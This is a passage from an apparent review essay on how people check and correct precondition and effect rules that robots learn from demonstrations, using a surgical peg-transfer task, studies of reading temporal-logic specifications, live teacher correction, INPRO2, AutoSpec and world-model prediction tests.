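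The graders had given the generated explanations higher marks than handwritten templates that had helped people learn in earlier studies. Yet some explanations with high marks contained a critical error, ignoring the structure of the circuit, and human experts had to remove them. The models, which included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may well explain better. Still, a teacher who reads a translation of a rule is checking the translation rather than the rule itself. If the translation adds "provided the peg is free" because a sensible rule would include that condition, the teacher will approve a condition that the robot doesn't have.

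### Judging everything that a specification allows

Predicting what rules allow is closer to what a teacher needs to do, and people are poor at it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 adults specifications in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating how quantities must behave over time. An STL specification might require a robot to stay at least two squares from its opponents for 30 steps and reach a flag within those steps.

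The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant judged 30 cases, which paired a starting map with a specification that limited the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. There were three possible answers:

- The specification is valid.
- It is invalid because no plan can meet it.
- It is invalid because some plans that meet it let blue lose.

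On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who approved everything without reading would have scored 50% on average.

The average also hides a difference that matters for safety. People were right more often than wrong when a specification was valid, but wrong more often than right when it allowed blue to lose, and both differences were large. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to approve whatever one is checking. They suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, even though the question was about all plans.

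The cases in which blue could lose are the closest match in these experiments to the missing condition. The specifications in those cases permit some bad plans as well as good ones, just as the ring rule permits moves to occupied pegs as well as free ones. But the participants had help that a teacher would lack. They knew exactly what counted as winning, and the map showed any opponents they had to avoid, whereas a teacher who reads the ring rule sees no board with an occupied peg on it.

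Siu and colleagues also tested whether the format made a difference, presenting specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. People who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) did somewhat better, though their scores varied widely. The 13 participants who knew the most about formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. A hospital would therefore learn little about whether the rules are safe by asking an expert reader how sure they are.

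### Do readers improve if they work through examples?

In a follow-up from the same laboratory, also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people think harder before answering. They recruited 55 adults for a similar game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent. Each participant judged ten specifications, this time only as valid or invalid.

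One group only had to say whether a specification was valid. Two other groups first had to draw paths on the map. They had to draw three paths that met the specification and won before calling it valid, or one path that met it and lost before calling it invalid. For one of these two groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
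| Answer only | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths, no feedback | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although the exercise roughly doubled the time people spent. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Hurley and colleagues consider this rate unacceptable for most practical uses.

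The paths people drew suggest why the exercise helped so little. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. Correct paths tended to go with correct answers when the specification was valid, but with wrong answers when it was invalid. This is likely because people found three winning paths, as instructed, and approved a specification that also allowed losing ones. Like three successful demonstrations, three winning paths cannot show that a bad outcome is impossible.

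One participant took a better approach and imagined a robot that was trying to get caught. If that robot couldn't get caught, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. A teacher could read the ring rules the same way, by asking how a robot could deliberately cause a collision without breaking them. This makes it easier to think of an occupied peg, but the teacher could still miss it.

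It is tempting to read the two studies as an improvement from 45% to 65%, but the figures are not comparable. Random guessing gives 33% with three options and 50% with two. A common correction for guessing with $k$ options is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Correcting for guessing turns 45% into 0.18 and 65% into 0.30, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The correction assumes that people who don't know the answer choose evenly among the options, and a tendency to approve violates that assumption. In the earlier study, someone who rejected a bad specification for the wrong reason also got no credit, whereas in the later study, which had two options, the same rejection counted as correct. The later study also used longer specifications and a different game, and left out people who had evidently given up.

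The approval bias did not clearly reappear in the later study, where the validity of a specification did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly. Siu and colleagues found signs of the bias in data from another group's experiment and cite earlier work that also reported it. The bias is a plausible risk for anyone who approves robot rules, but the evidence doesn't show that it always occurs.

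### Readers supply what a formula leaves out

Experienced people can also misread logic. Two researchers attended a talk about robot planning with linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that no one pointed out. The incident led to a study by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), which tested students from three years of a logic course and 29 researchers with some experience of LTL.

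In the later rounds of the study, students misread 23% to 24% of the formulas they had to put into English, and researchers misread 15%. Both groups did worse when turning English sentences into formulas, with students getting 47% wrong and researchers 28%. A teacher who checks the robot's rules by writing a formal requirement, such as "no arm ever moves to an occupied peg", would have to do this harder task.

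People reading formulas more often added an "always" or "eventually" that wasn't there than overlooked one that was, though when writing formulas they more often left one out. One formula had no "always" in front, so it meant only that if the red light is on at the first moment, it will be on three steps later. Four researchers and four of the 11 students in the last round read it as holding at every moment, presumably because that would be the more sensible thing to state.

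A teacher could read the ring rule in the same way. "An arm at a ring may move to any peg within reach" sounds reasonable to someone who assumes the peg has room. The more familiar the task, the more automatically the teacher might fill in that condition. Going from "always" to "free" is my extrapolation, because "always" is a feature of the notation and "free" is a fact about the world.

Older research points in the same direction. Siu and colleagues describe experiments in which computer scientists trained in Z, a formal specification language, read specifications that referred to real things. They tended to reason informally about those things. Muggleton and colleagues, however, found that familiar names made programs easier to understand. A name such as `reachable` may therefore help a teacher apply a rule while making it harder to see that the rule omits something. In another study that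 Siu and colleagues cite, students in a specification course interpreted Z symbols correctly 89% of the time, but incomplete operations only 63% of the time.

Training reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. *Little Tricky Logic* found fewer among researchers than among students, and a follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, again found mistakes even among experts. The follow-up also covers a version of the logic for sequences that end, as a robot's plan does.

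### Would a surgeon do better with short rules?

Defenders of ILP can reasonably argue that its rules are easier to check than these results suggest. The worst results come from temporal logic, whose operators cause many of the errors. An ILP precondition describes a single moment, so it doesn't need operators such as "until". The ring rule also has only eight symbols, counting predicates and variables, whereas the specifications in the capture-the-flag study had 17 to 49. Most participants also had no special knowledge of what they were judging. A surgeon who has done peg transfer hundreds of times knows that task better than any volunteer knew an invented game. Hurley and colleagues think people familiar with the task would have been more useful participants.

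I find the point about notation fairly convincing for applying a single rule, but less so for predicting what the robot will do. The robot's behaviour comes from a planner that chains many rules together, so a teacher who wants to know whether a collision is possible has to think about sequences of actions, even if no rule mentions time. Translating the specifications into English also did not significantly improve accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were not the whole problem.

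Knowledge of the task could help or hinder a teacher who is checking a rule. A surgeon is more likely than a volunteer to remember that pegs can be occupied, but also more likely to assume that the rule already takes this into account. That assumption could be correct, because a constraint elsewhere in the program may forbid moves to occupied pegs. A reader who sees no "free" in the rule for moving therefore has to check all the other rules for something with the same effect before concluding that the robot lacks the condition.

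Reading should work better for restrictive errors. The requirement that ring and peg match in colour is written in the learned rule, so a teacher can question it. But it appears only as a variable used in two places, which a reader without training in logic could easily overlook.

No published study seems to have tested directly whether people can find errors in rules that a robot has learned from demonstrations. Meli and Fiorini compared their rules with handwritten ones, which shows how good the rules are but not whether a surgeon would spot their errors. The same gap exists outside ILP. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable, and none had tested that claim on anyone other than its own authors.

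Researchers could run a simple, direct test by giving people who know the task a mix of correct rule sets and rule sets with one condition removed, without telling them how many are faulty. They would need to count false alarms as well as missed errors, because a reader who rejects every rule set would miss no errors. Until someone runs such a test, a teacher's approval is weak evidence that no condition is missing.

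### Putting the missing condition on the page

Readers may notice missing conditions more easily if they see more than the rule alone. Siu and colleagues suggest showing several specifications and asking which one is valid, which makes it harder to simply approve a rule. They also suggest pairing rules with examples of the behaviour they produce. Hurley and colleagues propose showing readers edge cases in which the robot only just obeys the specification. They also wonder whether people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers, would be better at checking the rules. Neither group has tested these ideas.

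*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes an LTL tutor that shows two readings of a formula side by side. For "x until y", for instance, one reading lets x stay true when y becomes true, while the other requires x to become false. The difference is easier to see when comparing two concrete readings than when looking at the formula alone.

A similar contrast for the ring task would use two preconditions that both fit the demonstrations, "reachable" and "reachable and free". These rules agree about every free peg but differ about a reachable peg with a ring on it. A program could show the teacher such a scene, and the teacher would only have to decide whether the arm may move there. Anyone who knows peg transfer can do that, and it is easier than noticing that a condition is missing from a rule. Programs that search for a violation of a written requirement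 can also produce such scenes, but this contrast needs only the two rules.

An even simpler aid would be to list what the rule leaves out. In the simplified example with eight possible preconditions, a learner that returned only "reachable" would have left out that the peg was free and that the arm held a ring, both of which were true in every successful move. A program could print these two facts beside the rule, with a question about whether the robot needs either condition. The teacher would say that the peg must be free but that the arm doesn't need to hold a ring.

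With a realistic vocabulary the list could become long, and a tired reader might start approving items without checking them. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a list helps. The list also can't include a fact for which the robot has no predicate, such as the other arm being in the way, so the teacher would again have to think of that unprompted.

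## Can a teacher correct the rules while the robot works?

A teacher who watches the robot may be reminded that a peg can be occupied when the robot proposes to carry the red ring to a red peg that already holds a blue one, while a teacher who reads the rules on paper has to think of that case unprompted. Meli and Fiorini used this kind of supervision to repair rules their system had learned from recordings. Their reported average score rose, but some rules became more permissive.

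### What the recordings taught

A user steered the two arms through three versions of peg transfer. In the first, all four rings started on grey pegs, across the board from the pegs of their own colour, so one arm had to pass each ring to the other. In the second, the arms didn't need to pass rings to each other, but rings started on pegs of the wrong colour, and the arms had to move one to a grey peg temporarily. In the third, the blue ring wasn't on a peg at the start, and it fell before reaching its own peg, so an arm had to grasp it again.

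ILASP weights each example by the software's confidence about the type of action. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between segment $i$ of a recording and action type $j$, this confidence is

$$\rho_{ij} = 1 - \frac{d_{ij}}{\sum_{k} d_{ik}}$$

This number is not a true probability, since a segment equally far from all six actions gets a confidence of 0.83 for each of them. The system therefore discards examples whose confidence is below the average for their action. ILASP needed about a minute per action to learn preconditions from the remaining examples.

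The system learns effects more simply. For each kind of fact, it finds the actions during which such facts first appeared and picks the action with the highest average confidence as the cause. It does the same for facts that disappeared.

Meli and Fiorini compared the learned rules with handwritten ones. They calculated a median F1 score for each of six actions and five kinds of fact, and the mean of these medians was 0.88. The mean was 0.64 when the software recognised actions from the arms' motion alone, and 0.73 without the counterexamples about the arm that did not act.

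A score of 0.88 sounds respectable, but the rules behind it contain the missing "free" condition and a false effect. With the time steps left out, the false effect reads:

```
initiated(placed(ring, Colour, peg, Peg)) :-
    move(Arm, peg, Peg), colour(Colour).
```

According to this rule, an arm places a ring on a peg just by moving there, without opening its gripper. Since `Colour` can be any colour, it also implies that rings of every colour end up on the peg at once. A planner that uses the rule will count the red ring as delivered when the arm arrives, so the plan can end with the ring still in the gripper. A plausible cause of this error is that a ring is already around the peg when the arm finishes its move, just before the release.

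The median F1 score for this effect was 1.00. The test paired each random scene with one possible action, and only a move to a peg triggers the error. If most of the pairs involved other actions, the median would be 1.00 even if the rule were wrong about every move to a peg.

### Approving one action at a time

Meli, Bombieri and colleagues first tried live correction in a simulated task, described in their 2022 workshop paper *Inductive learning of surgical task knowledge from intra-operative expert feedback*. At the start, the robot didn't know it had to pull a ring off its peg before carrying it away. After grasping the yellow ring, it proposed to move straight to the yellow peg. The user rejected this and typed in the missing action, extraction.

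The system then deleted all its rules for moving to a peg because they had produced a bad plan. It had one rejected example of that action and no approved ones, so it learned no replacement, and the user had to command the next move as well. From that move, it learned a rule that lets an arm move to any reachable peg and a constraint that forbids this while the ring in its gripper is still on another peg. The constraint prevents the mistake the user saw, but it does not forbid moves to occupied pegs. If the deleted rules had forbidden such moves, the correction would have removed that restriction.

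The 2025 system works in a similar way but also corrects effects. Meli and Fiorini describe the following loop:

1. The planner proposes an action, and the teacher approves or rejects it.
2. The system stores an approved action as a positive example and a rejected one as a negative example, together with the facts that the sensors report at that moment.
3. After a rejection, the teacher names a different action, which becomes a positive example.
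4. The robot carries out the approved or substituted action. The system compares the facts before and after it, and stores the changes as examples of effects.
5. If there was a rejection, ILASP relearns the rules for the rejected action, for its substitute and for any facts that changed.

They tested this in simulation on three scenes, which required direct placement, then handovers, then clearing occupied pegs. The robot took 42 actions. The teacher rejected 13 proposals, or nearly a third, and each rejection triggered relearning, which typically took about three seconds.

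The corrections removed the false effect, so the model no longer predicts that a ring is on a peg just because an arm has moved there. However, the rule for moving to a peg still lacked the "free" condition, even though the third scene had occupied pegs. Meli and Fiorini give the number of rejections but not the reason for each, so it is unclear whether the robot ever proposed a move to an occupied peg. If it did, ILASP may have learned some other condition that also fit the rejection.

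### How a higher score can hide a worse rule

Meli and Fiorini report that the mean F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.93 after the lessons, but the eleven medians in their table average 0.87. The score for predicting when an arm is at a ring fell from 1.00 to 0.29, and the reported mean of 0.93 would be roughly right if that score had stayed at 1.00. So the printed scores don't show an overall improvement.

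Even a correct mean would reveal little about safety, because F1 weights permissive and restrictive errors equally. Let $TP$ be the number of actions that the learned rules rightly allow, $FP$ the number they wrongly allow, and $FN$ the number they wrongly forbid. Then

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Permissive errors lower precision, $P$, and restrictive errors lower recall, $R$, but swapping the two values leaves $F_1$ unchanged.

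The rules for the three kinds of move show what this can hide. The table gives medians, with the interquartile range in brackets. This is the gap between the scores a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranked scenes.

| Move to | Lessons | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ring | before | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.67 |
| a ring | after | 0.50 (1.00) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.67 |
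| a peg | before | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.75) | 0.40 |
| a peg | after | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.93 |
| the centre | before | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 |
| the centre | after | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 |

For moving to a ring, precision and recall swapped values after the lessons, so F1 stayed at 0.67. Before the lessons, the rule required an open gripper, but it also required the arm to be able to reach the peg of the ring's colour, which forbade many harmless moves. Afterwards, the rule no longer required an open gripper, so it wrongly allowed an arm to move to a second ring while still holding the first.

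A version of the score that gives precision more weight would have registered the change:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, which favours precision, the score is 0.83 when $P = 1$ and $R = 0.5$, and 0.56 when $P = 0.5$ and $R = 1$. The score is only a summary, so a hospital would also want to know how many scenes contain a permitted collision, and which ones.

The rule for moving to a peg is more troubling because the table marks it as improved, with median F1 rising from 0.40 to 0.93. Median precision was 1.00 both times, but the interquartile range of precision widened from 0.00 to 1.00. Since precision can't be below 0 or above 1, a range of 1.00 means that precision was 0 in at least a quarter of the scenes, so every move to a peg that the rules allowed in those scenes was wrong. Precision is undefined when the rules allow no move, but such scenes probably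 don't explain the zeros. The stricter rules from before the lessons should have produced more such scenes, yet zeros were rarer then.

Median precision can be 1.00 even if the rules fail in nearly half of the scenes, and the interquartile range can also hide failures. If the rules permitted a collision in 240 of the 1,000 scenes and were perfect in the rest, median precision would be 1.00 and the interquartile range would be 0.00. The scenes are also random, whereas a planner searches for short plans, so if a missing condition allows a shortcut, the planner will find it far more often than random sampling would.

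All three rules for moving became more permissive, probably in part because of how the system learns during live teaching. At that stage, the rules define which actions the robot may take, and the program can choose at most one of them at each step. An example in which the left arm moved and the right arm did not is therefore compatible with a rule that permits either arm to move. This contrast between the arms had helped to tighten the rules learned from recordings, but in live teaching only a rejection can eliminate a rule that is too loose. The teacher made 13 rejections in total, spread over several actions.

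### Safe while the teacher is watching

Meli and Fiorini conclude that execution is "guaranteed to be safe, neglecting human fallacies", because the robot never acts without the teacher's approval. A bad rule can therefore produce only a bad proposal. This is an advantage over letting the robot act on the learned rules alone. But the guarantee comes from the teacher, and it would hold even if the robot proposed actions at random.

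A small calculation shows how much the exception for human error matters. Suppose a teacher overlooks each bad proposal with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance of letting at least one of 13 through is

$$1-(1-q)^{13}$$

This comes to 12% if the teacher misses one bad proposal in a hundred, and 49% if the teacher misses one in twenty. Some of the rejected actions in the simulation may have been useless rather than harmful, but real surgery involves many more than 42 actions. Although better rules would produce fewer bad proposals, a teacher who has approved two hundred sensible actions in a row may not look closely at the next one. Siu and colleagues found that people judging specifications tend to approve them, and that tendency would make this problem worse.

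A mistaken approval also has a lasting effect, because it becomes a positive example. In the simplified version of the task with eight possible preconditions, approving a move to an occupied peg eliminates every precondition that contains "free", including the true one. The examples from live teaching have no penalty weights, so ILASP can't treat the approval as noise. If the teacher later rejects an identical move, no rule can fit both answers.

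Rejections can also mislead the learner. A teacher may reject an action because it is dangerous or because it is pointless, and Meli and Fiorini's system stores both kinds as forbidden. If the robot proposes to move an empty arm to a free peg, a teacher who wants to continue the task could reasonably say no. The learner would then have to find a rule that forbids a harmless move.

Meli and Fiorini did not run a user study, but they say one will be needed to apply the method to more complex tasks and physical robots. It could measure how often teachers miss a bad proposal, and whether they miss them more often as the robot improves. It would also have to test the interface. In the 2022 version, the user typed "yes", "no" or an action in logic notation at a command line, which few surgeons could do during an operation.

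### Finding the faulty rule

A teacher's rejection shows that there is an error but not where it is. The rule may lack a condition, or the camera may have missed a ring. If the camera missed a ring, the stored facts describe an occupied peg as free, and the learner has to explain why the robot may not move to it.

Ehud Shapiro worked on this problem in the early 1980s under the name algorithmic debugging. His method treats the programmer as an oracle, someone who can say whether any particular statement is true. When a program reaches a false conclusion, the debugger goes back through the reasoning and asks about each step. In the ring task, the exchange would go like this:

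1. The program concludes that the left arm may move to the red peg, and the teacher says that this is wrong.
2. The debugger asks whether the left arm is at a ring. The teacher says yes.
3. It asks whether the left arm can reach the red peg. The teacher says yes again.
4. The conditions are true and the conclusion is false, so the rule itself must be at fault.

If the teacher had answered that the peg is out of reach, the debugger would have examined the definition of "reachable" instead. The questions are easy to answer because each is about one fact in the scene in front of the teacher. The answers identify the faulty rule but not the condition it lacks.

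Shapiro's *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* (1981) describes a learner that proposes rules and revises them when facts refute them. It shows that, for certain classes of theories, the learner can identify the correct theory "in the limit", meaning that it settles on correct rules after a finite number of mistakes and keeps them, provided the facts it receives eventually expose every error. But there is no way to tell when the learner has made its last mistake. A teacher with the same kind of guarantee would know that the robot will eventually need no supervision, but not whether it has reached that point.

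### Letting the learner ask

A learner can also choose its own questions instead of waiting for a bad proposal. Marvin, a 1980s program by Claude Sammut and Ranan Banerji, learned concepts by showing its trainer examples and asking whether they belonged. Sammut's *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming* traces the background of this work to a 1956 psychology book by Bruner, Goodnow and Austin. They had observed that one strategy people use to learn a concept is to take a positive example, change a single feature, and find out whether the result still counts.

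This strategy would settle the simplified ring task in three questions. Start from a successful move in which the peg was reachable, the arm held a ring and the peg was free, and change one fact at a time:

| Question to the teacher | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| May the arm go if the peg is out of reach? | no | "reachable" is necessary |
| May it go without a ring? | yes | "holding a ring" is unnecessary |
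| May it go if the peg is occupied? | no | "free" is necessary |

With $n$ facts, $n$ questions are enough to identify one of the $2^n$ possible preconditions. The robot doesn't need to carry out any of the moves. The method assumes that the precondition is a plain list of conditions, that the vocabulary contains the relevant fact, and that each fact can change on its own. This last assumption often fails with physical objects. For instance, moving a peg out of one arm's reach may put it within reach of the other.

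Answering a full list of such questions becomes tiring when the vocabulary is large, so it helps to ask only when a rule looks suspect. *User Interactions and Negative Examples to Improve the Learning of Semantic Rules* (2023), by Suárez-Hernández, Andriella and colleagues, describes a simple warning sign used in a system called INPRO2. If the robot can plan a shorter route to the goal than the teacher takes, one of its rules may be too permissive.

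INPRO2 lets therapists teach a robot board exercises, which the robot can later give to people with cognitive impairments. In one exercise, odd numbers move right and even numbers move up, one square at a time. The system starts with very strict rules and merges actions that have the same effects, dropping any conditions they don't share. After one run, it had merged the two kinds of move into a single rule that let any number go to any empty square. In the second run, the teacher moved the number 113 one square to the right. The robot had planned to move it straight to the last column, so it asked whether that would have been allowed. When the teacher said no, the system split the merged rule back into its stricter parts. The system needed only two runs and this one answer to learn the exercise.

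The merged rule was too permissive, but it still required the destination to be empty, the equivalent of "free" in this exercise. It kept this condition because every demonstrated move had gone to an empty square, and merging drops only the conditions that differ between examples. How a learner responds to a correction therefore affects safety. INPRO2 goes back to stricter rules, whereas ILASP looks for the shortest rules that fit the enlarged set of examples.

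Suárez-Hernández and colleagues measured the value of the questions with 1,000 simulated teaching sessions for each of four exercises. Each cell in the table shows the average number of demonstrated moves, followed by the average number of questions:

| Exercise | Random questions after 15% of moves | Questions after every move if possible | Questions guided by planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling a name | 15 / 2 | 10 / 8 | 15 / 2 |
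| Ordering numbers | 15 / 2 | 10 / 8 | 15 / 2 |
| Odd and even | 12 / 2 | 7 / 5 | 7 / 1 |
| Pacman | 18 / 3 | 18 / 16 | 18 / 3 |

Without negative examples, the system couldn't learn the first three exercises. Planning helped only with odd and even numbers, where the overly permissive rule allowed a shorter plan than the teacher's. In the spelling exercise, the letters must be placed from left to right. Placing them in the wrong order takes just as many moves, so the robot's plan is no shorter than the teacher's and the system has no reason to flag it.

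Without the "free" condition, the rules do allow a shortcut. In the recording where a ring had to wait on a grey peg, a robot using INPRO2's method could have asked why the other ring didn't go straight to its own peg. It would need to know the goal, which INPRO2 learns by adding a "goal achieved" fact at the end of each run. Like Baert and colleagues' method, which also learns from detours, this works only if a demonstration includes an occupied peg.

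If the robot asks "could you have done this?" instead of asking for approval, the teacher is less likely to reject a move just because it is unhelpful, since the question is about what is allowed. A careless answer also produces a bad rule but no immediate collision. INPRO2 still assumes that the teacher is always right, and its main results come from simulated teachers. Human participants taught a physical robot only as a qualitative demonstration. An earlier workshop paper by Suárez-Hernández, Andriella and colleagues, *Proactive Learning of Cognitive Exercises with a Social Robot*, outlines a user study that would compare planned questions, random questions and questions after every move, measuring both the number of demonstrations and the mental effort of teaching. Participants would be asked to undo their mistakes, so the study would not show what happens when a teacher doesn't notice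 one.

### Revising rules from labelled recordings

A teacher can label recordings afterwards instead of judging every action as it happens. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with safety rules written by experts and revises them using recordings that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules apply to agents based on large language models, including simulated household robots. Each label covers a whole recording, so the person labelling it doesn't have to identify the action that caused the problem.

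AutoSpec first runs the current rules on the recordings and collects the mistakes. ILASP then looks for the few predicates that best separate the missed dangers from the false alarms. The system uses these predicates to propose edits, which can add or drop a condition, add an exception, or add a new rule. It tests the edited versions on the labelled recordings, keeps the best one and repeats. For example, if a rule blocks all file deletions and causes false alarms about temporary files, AutoSpec can add an exception for temporary files and keep the rest of the experts' rule. In contrast, the 2022 surgical system discarded everything it had learned about a rejected action.

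These rules state when to block an action, so a "positive" is now an unsafe recording. Missed dangers lower recall, and false alarms lower precision. These effects are reversed in the other project, which matters when comparing F1 scores across the two.

Ma and colleagues used 191 recordings of agents running code and 100 of household robots. In the test, the experts' rules for code raised 31 false alarms and missed one unsafe case. The revised rules raised two and missed none, for an F1 score of 0.98. For the household robots, the experts' rules raised no false alarms but missed 35 unsafe cases, while the revised rules raised four and missed three, for an F1 score of 0.93.

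The second result probably overstates how well the rules would handle new household tasks, because the test seems to have included recordings used to revise the rules. Ma and colleagues describe the two sets as separate, but three missed cases at the reported recall of 0.942 imply 52 unsafe recordings, which is the number in the entire household set. In another test, they learned rules from 70% of the recordings and tried them on the rest. In that test, the rules had an F1 score of 0.84 for the household robots and missed one unsafe task in nine.

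Ten practitioners rated AutoSpec's rules as much easier to understand, modify and trust than the decisions of a language model used as a classifier. But they saw the correct label for each case before rating, so the study measured their preferences and didn't test whether they could spot a bad rule.

Using AutoSpec for the ring task would require recordings of moves to occupied pegs, labelled unsafe. On a physical robot, somebody would have to let the collision happen or stage it, so simulation is the obvious place to collect them. The scoring would also need to change. AutoSpec ranks edited rule sets by F1 and breaks ties in favour of higher precision. If one set raised no false alarms but missed half of the unsafe cases, and another caught every unsafe case but half its alarms were false, both would score 0.67, and AutoSpec would choose the first. A surgical team would want the second,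 and could get it by ranking rule sets first by how few unsafe cases they miss.

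## Do the rules predict what the robot's actions will do?

A label that covers a whole recording doesn't show which action went wrong. A finer check treats the learned rules as a world model and tests their predictions one action at a time. The tester starts from a known state $s$, chooses an action, and works out from the rules which facts should be true afterwards. If the action adds the facts in $e^+$ and removes those in $e^-$, and everything else stays as it was, the predicted next state is

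$$\hat{s}' = (s \setminus e^-) \cup e^+$$

The robot then takes the action, the sensors report the actual next state $s'$, and a program compares the two.

Such a test would catch the false effect that Meli and Fiorini's system learned, which is that rings of every colour are on a peg as soon as an arm moves there. If the left arm carries the red ring to the red peg, the rules predict that the blue, green and yellow rings will be there too, but the camera shows them elsewhere. Only one rule predicts that rings will be on a peg after a move, so that rule must be wrong.

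The test could still miss part of the error. The red ring may already surround the peg when the arm arrives, and the software would then count the ring as placed even though the gripper still holds it. The prediction and observation would agree about the red ring because both rely on the same definition of "placed".

The type of mismatch suggests what is wrong with the rules:

| Prediction | Observation | Likely fault |
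|---|---|---|
| a fact becomes true | it stays false | false effect |
| a fact stays the same | it changes | missing effect |
| the action is possible | it fails | missing precondition |
| the action is impossible | it succeeds | unnecessary precondition |

The percentage of facts that a model predicts correctly is a misleading score, because most facts don't change. If a scene has 40 facts and grasping a ring changes two of them, a model that always predicts "nothing changes" gets 95% right. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (Shindo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns symbolic rules for Atari-style video games, with a language model proposing edits to the rules. Its measure counts only changes, so a model that predicts no change scores zero.

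They also test the rules on actions that the player didn't take. The system saves the game's state, then runs the same sequence of actions in the real game and through the rules. In the game Kangaroo, the rules scored 0.72 out of 1 for predicting changes in observed play and 0.61 when the system chose other actions. In King Kong, the scores were 0.58 and 0.38. The two scores don't cover exactly the same facts, but one would expect a drop if the rules partly fit the recorded play by luck. The agent using these rules still got the highest game score of all the methods compared on King Kong, so good results in a task don't imply good predictions.

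### Finding the rule at fault

When a prediction is wrong, a program can list the rules that led to it, and a person can read them. A neural world model predicts the next state with a trained network, and each prediction depends on so many weights that nobody could trace an error to a single one. Retraining the network on the failed case may correct the error but may also alter other predictions, and finding out which ones takes further tests. Editing a rule can also alter other predictions, but a person can see from the rule's conditions which situations are affected. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) draws a similar contrast between world models written as program code and the "opaque latent states" of neural ones.

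Some systems use this advantage to repair a model piece by piece. Shindo and colleagues trace a failure to its source, such as a missing predicate or a condition that is too broad, and edit only that part. *CASSANDRA* (2026) uses errors in predicted transitions to select which parts of a program to refine.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares planning with the two kinds of model in a simulated 12-step task. A planner that used a program that predicted exactly scored 7.5, the same as with the true rules. A simple heuristic without a model scored 5.0, and a planner that used a language model to predict each next state scored 0. Calls to the language model limited that planner to looking two steps ahead instead of three. The software also treated unreadable answers as "nothing happens", so the score doesn't show how much of the failure came from wrong predictions.

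Symbolic rules don't always make the fault so easy to find, though. If a fact changes and no rule mentions the change, the error can't be traced to an existing rule, and the learner has to come up with a new one. The grounding may also be at fault. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (Li, Silver and colleagues, 2025) uses neural networks to decide whether predicates are true, and Borys and Stepanova point out that these predicates are hard to interpret. A tester could then trace an error to a particular condition without knowing what the condition means.

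### Testing that a move is forbidden

Effects are easier to test than preconditions. Every action the robot completes shows which facts changed, so each of the 42 actions in Meli and Fiorini's live teaching could also have tested the predicted effects. Somebody has to try an action to test whether it should be forbidden. For the ring robot, this means sending an arm with a ring to a peg that already has one. This might do little harm on a training board, but nobody would run an equivalent test on a patient.

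Even trying the move might not reveal that the rule is missing the condition "free". An arm can physically reach an occupied peg, so the rules correctly predict that the arm will be at the peg. The condition belongs in the rule because people want to prevent a collision. The test can reveal that it is missing only if the vocabulary includes a fact that records the harm, such as a collision or a dropped ring, or if a person judges the move.

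A simulator can provide such a fact safely if it works out contact between objects independently of the learned rules. A simulator built from the learned rules would be useless for this because it would calculate the next state in the same way as the prediction, so the rules would score 100% with or without the missing condition. The alternative is to describe the situation to a teacher and ask whether the move is acceptable.

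An early study of peg transfer shows how much such a judgement can add. Meli, Fiorini and Sridharan (2020), in *Towards inductive learning of surgical task knowledge*, had 15 recordings of people doing the task. They labelled only one, because the recordings differed only in the order of the rings. The coloured pegs were always free in these recordings, so ILASP learned nothing about occupied pegs. They then added runs by a robot that used handwritten rules. One of these runs started with rings on the blue and red pegs and supplied 15 positive and 5 negative examples, from which ILASP learned the rule against moving to an occupied peg.

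People supplied the negative examples by marking which actions could not occur in each situation. The 2025 system had no such labels and missed the condition, even though one of its recordings also included occupied pegs. The two studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a learner needs both a scene with an occupied peg and a person to mark the move as impossible.

Meli and colleagues tested the learned rules by using them to plan for one simulated scene in which all the coloured pegs were occupied. The plan was correct, and they concluded that the learned knowledge was accurate, but one scene is weak evidence for that. They had also supplied the effects of the actions by hand, so the study didn't test learned effects.

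One of their learned rules differs from the handwritten version in a way that testing in a single scene can miss. The handwritten rule stops an arm from moving to a peg while both arms hold the same ring. The learned rule stops it while the other arm is at the centre with its gripper closed. The researchers treat the two rules as equivalent because both describe the moment after a handover. But if the other arm is waiting at the centre with a closed, empty gripper, the learned rule forbids a harmless move that the handwritten one allows. Repeating ordinary handovers would not reveal this difference.

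### Choosing a state where the rules disagree

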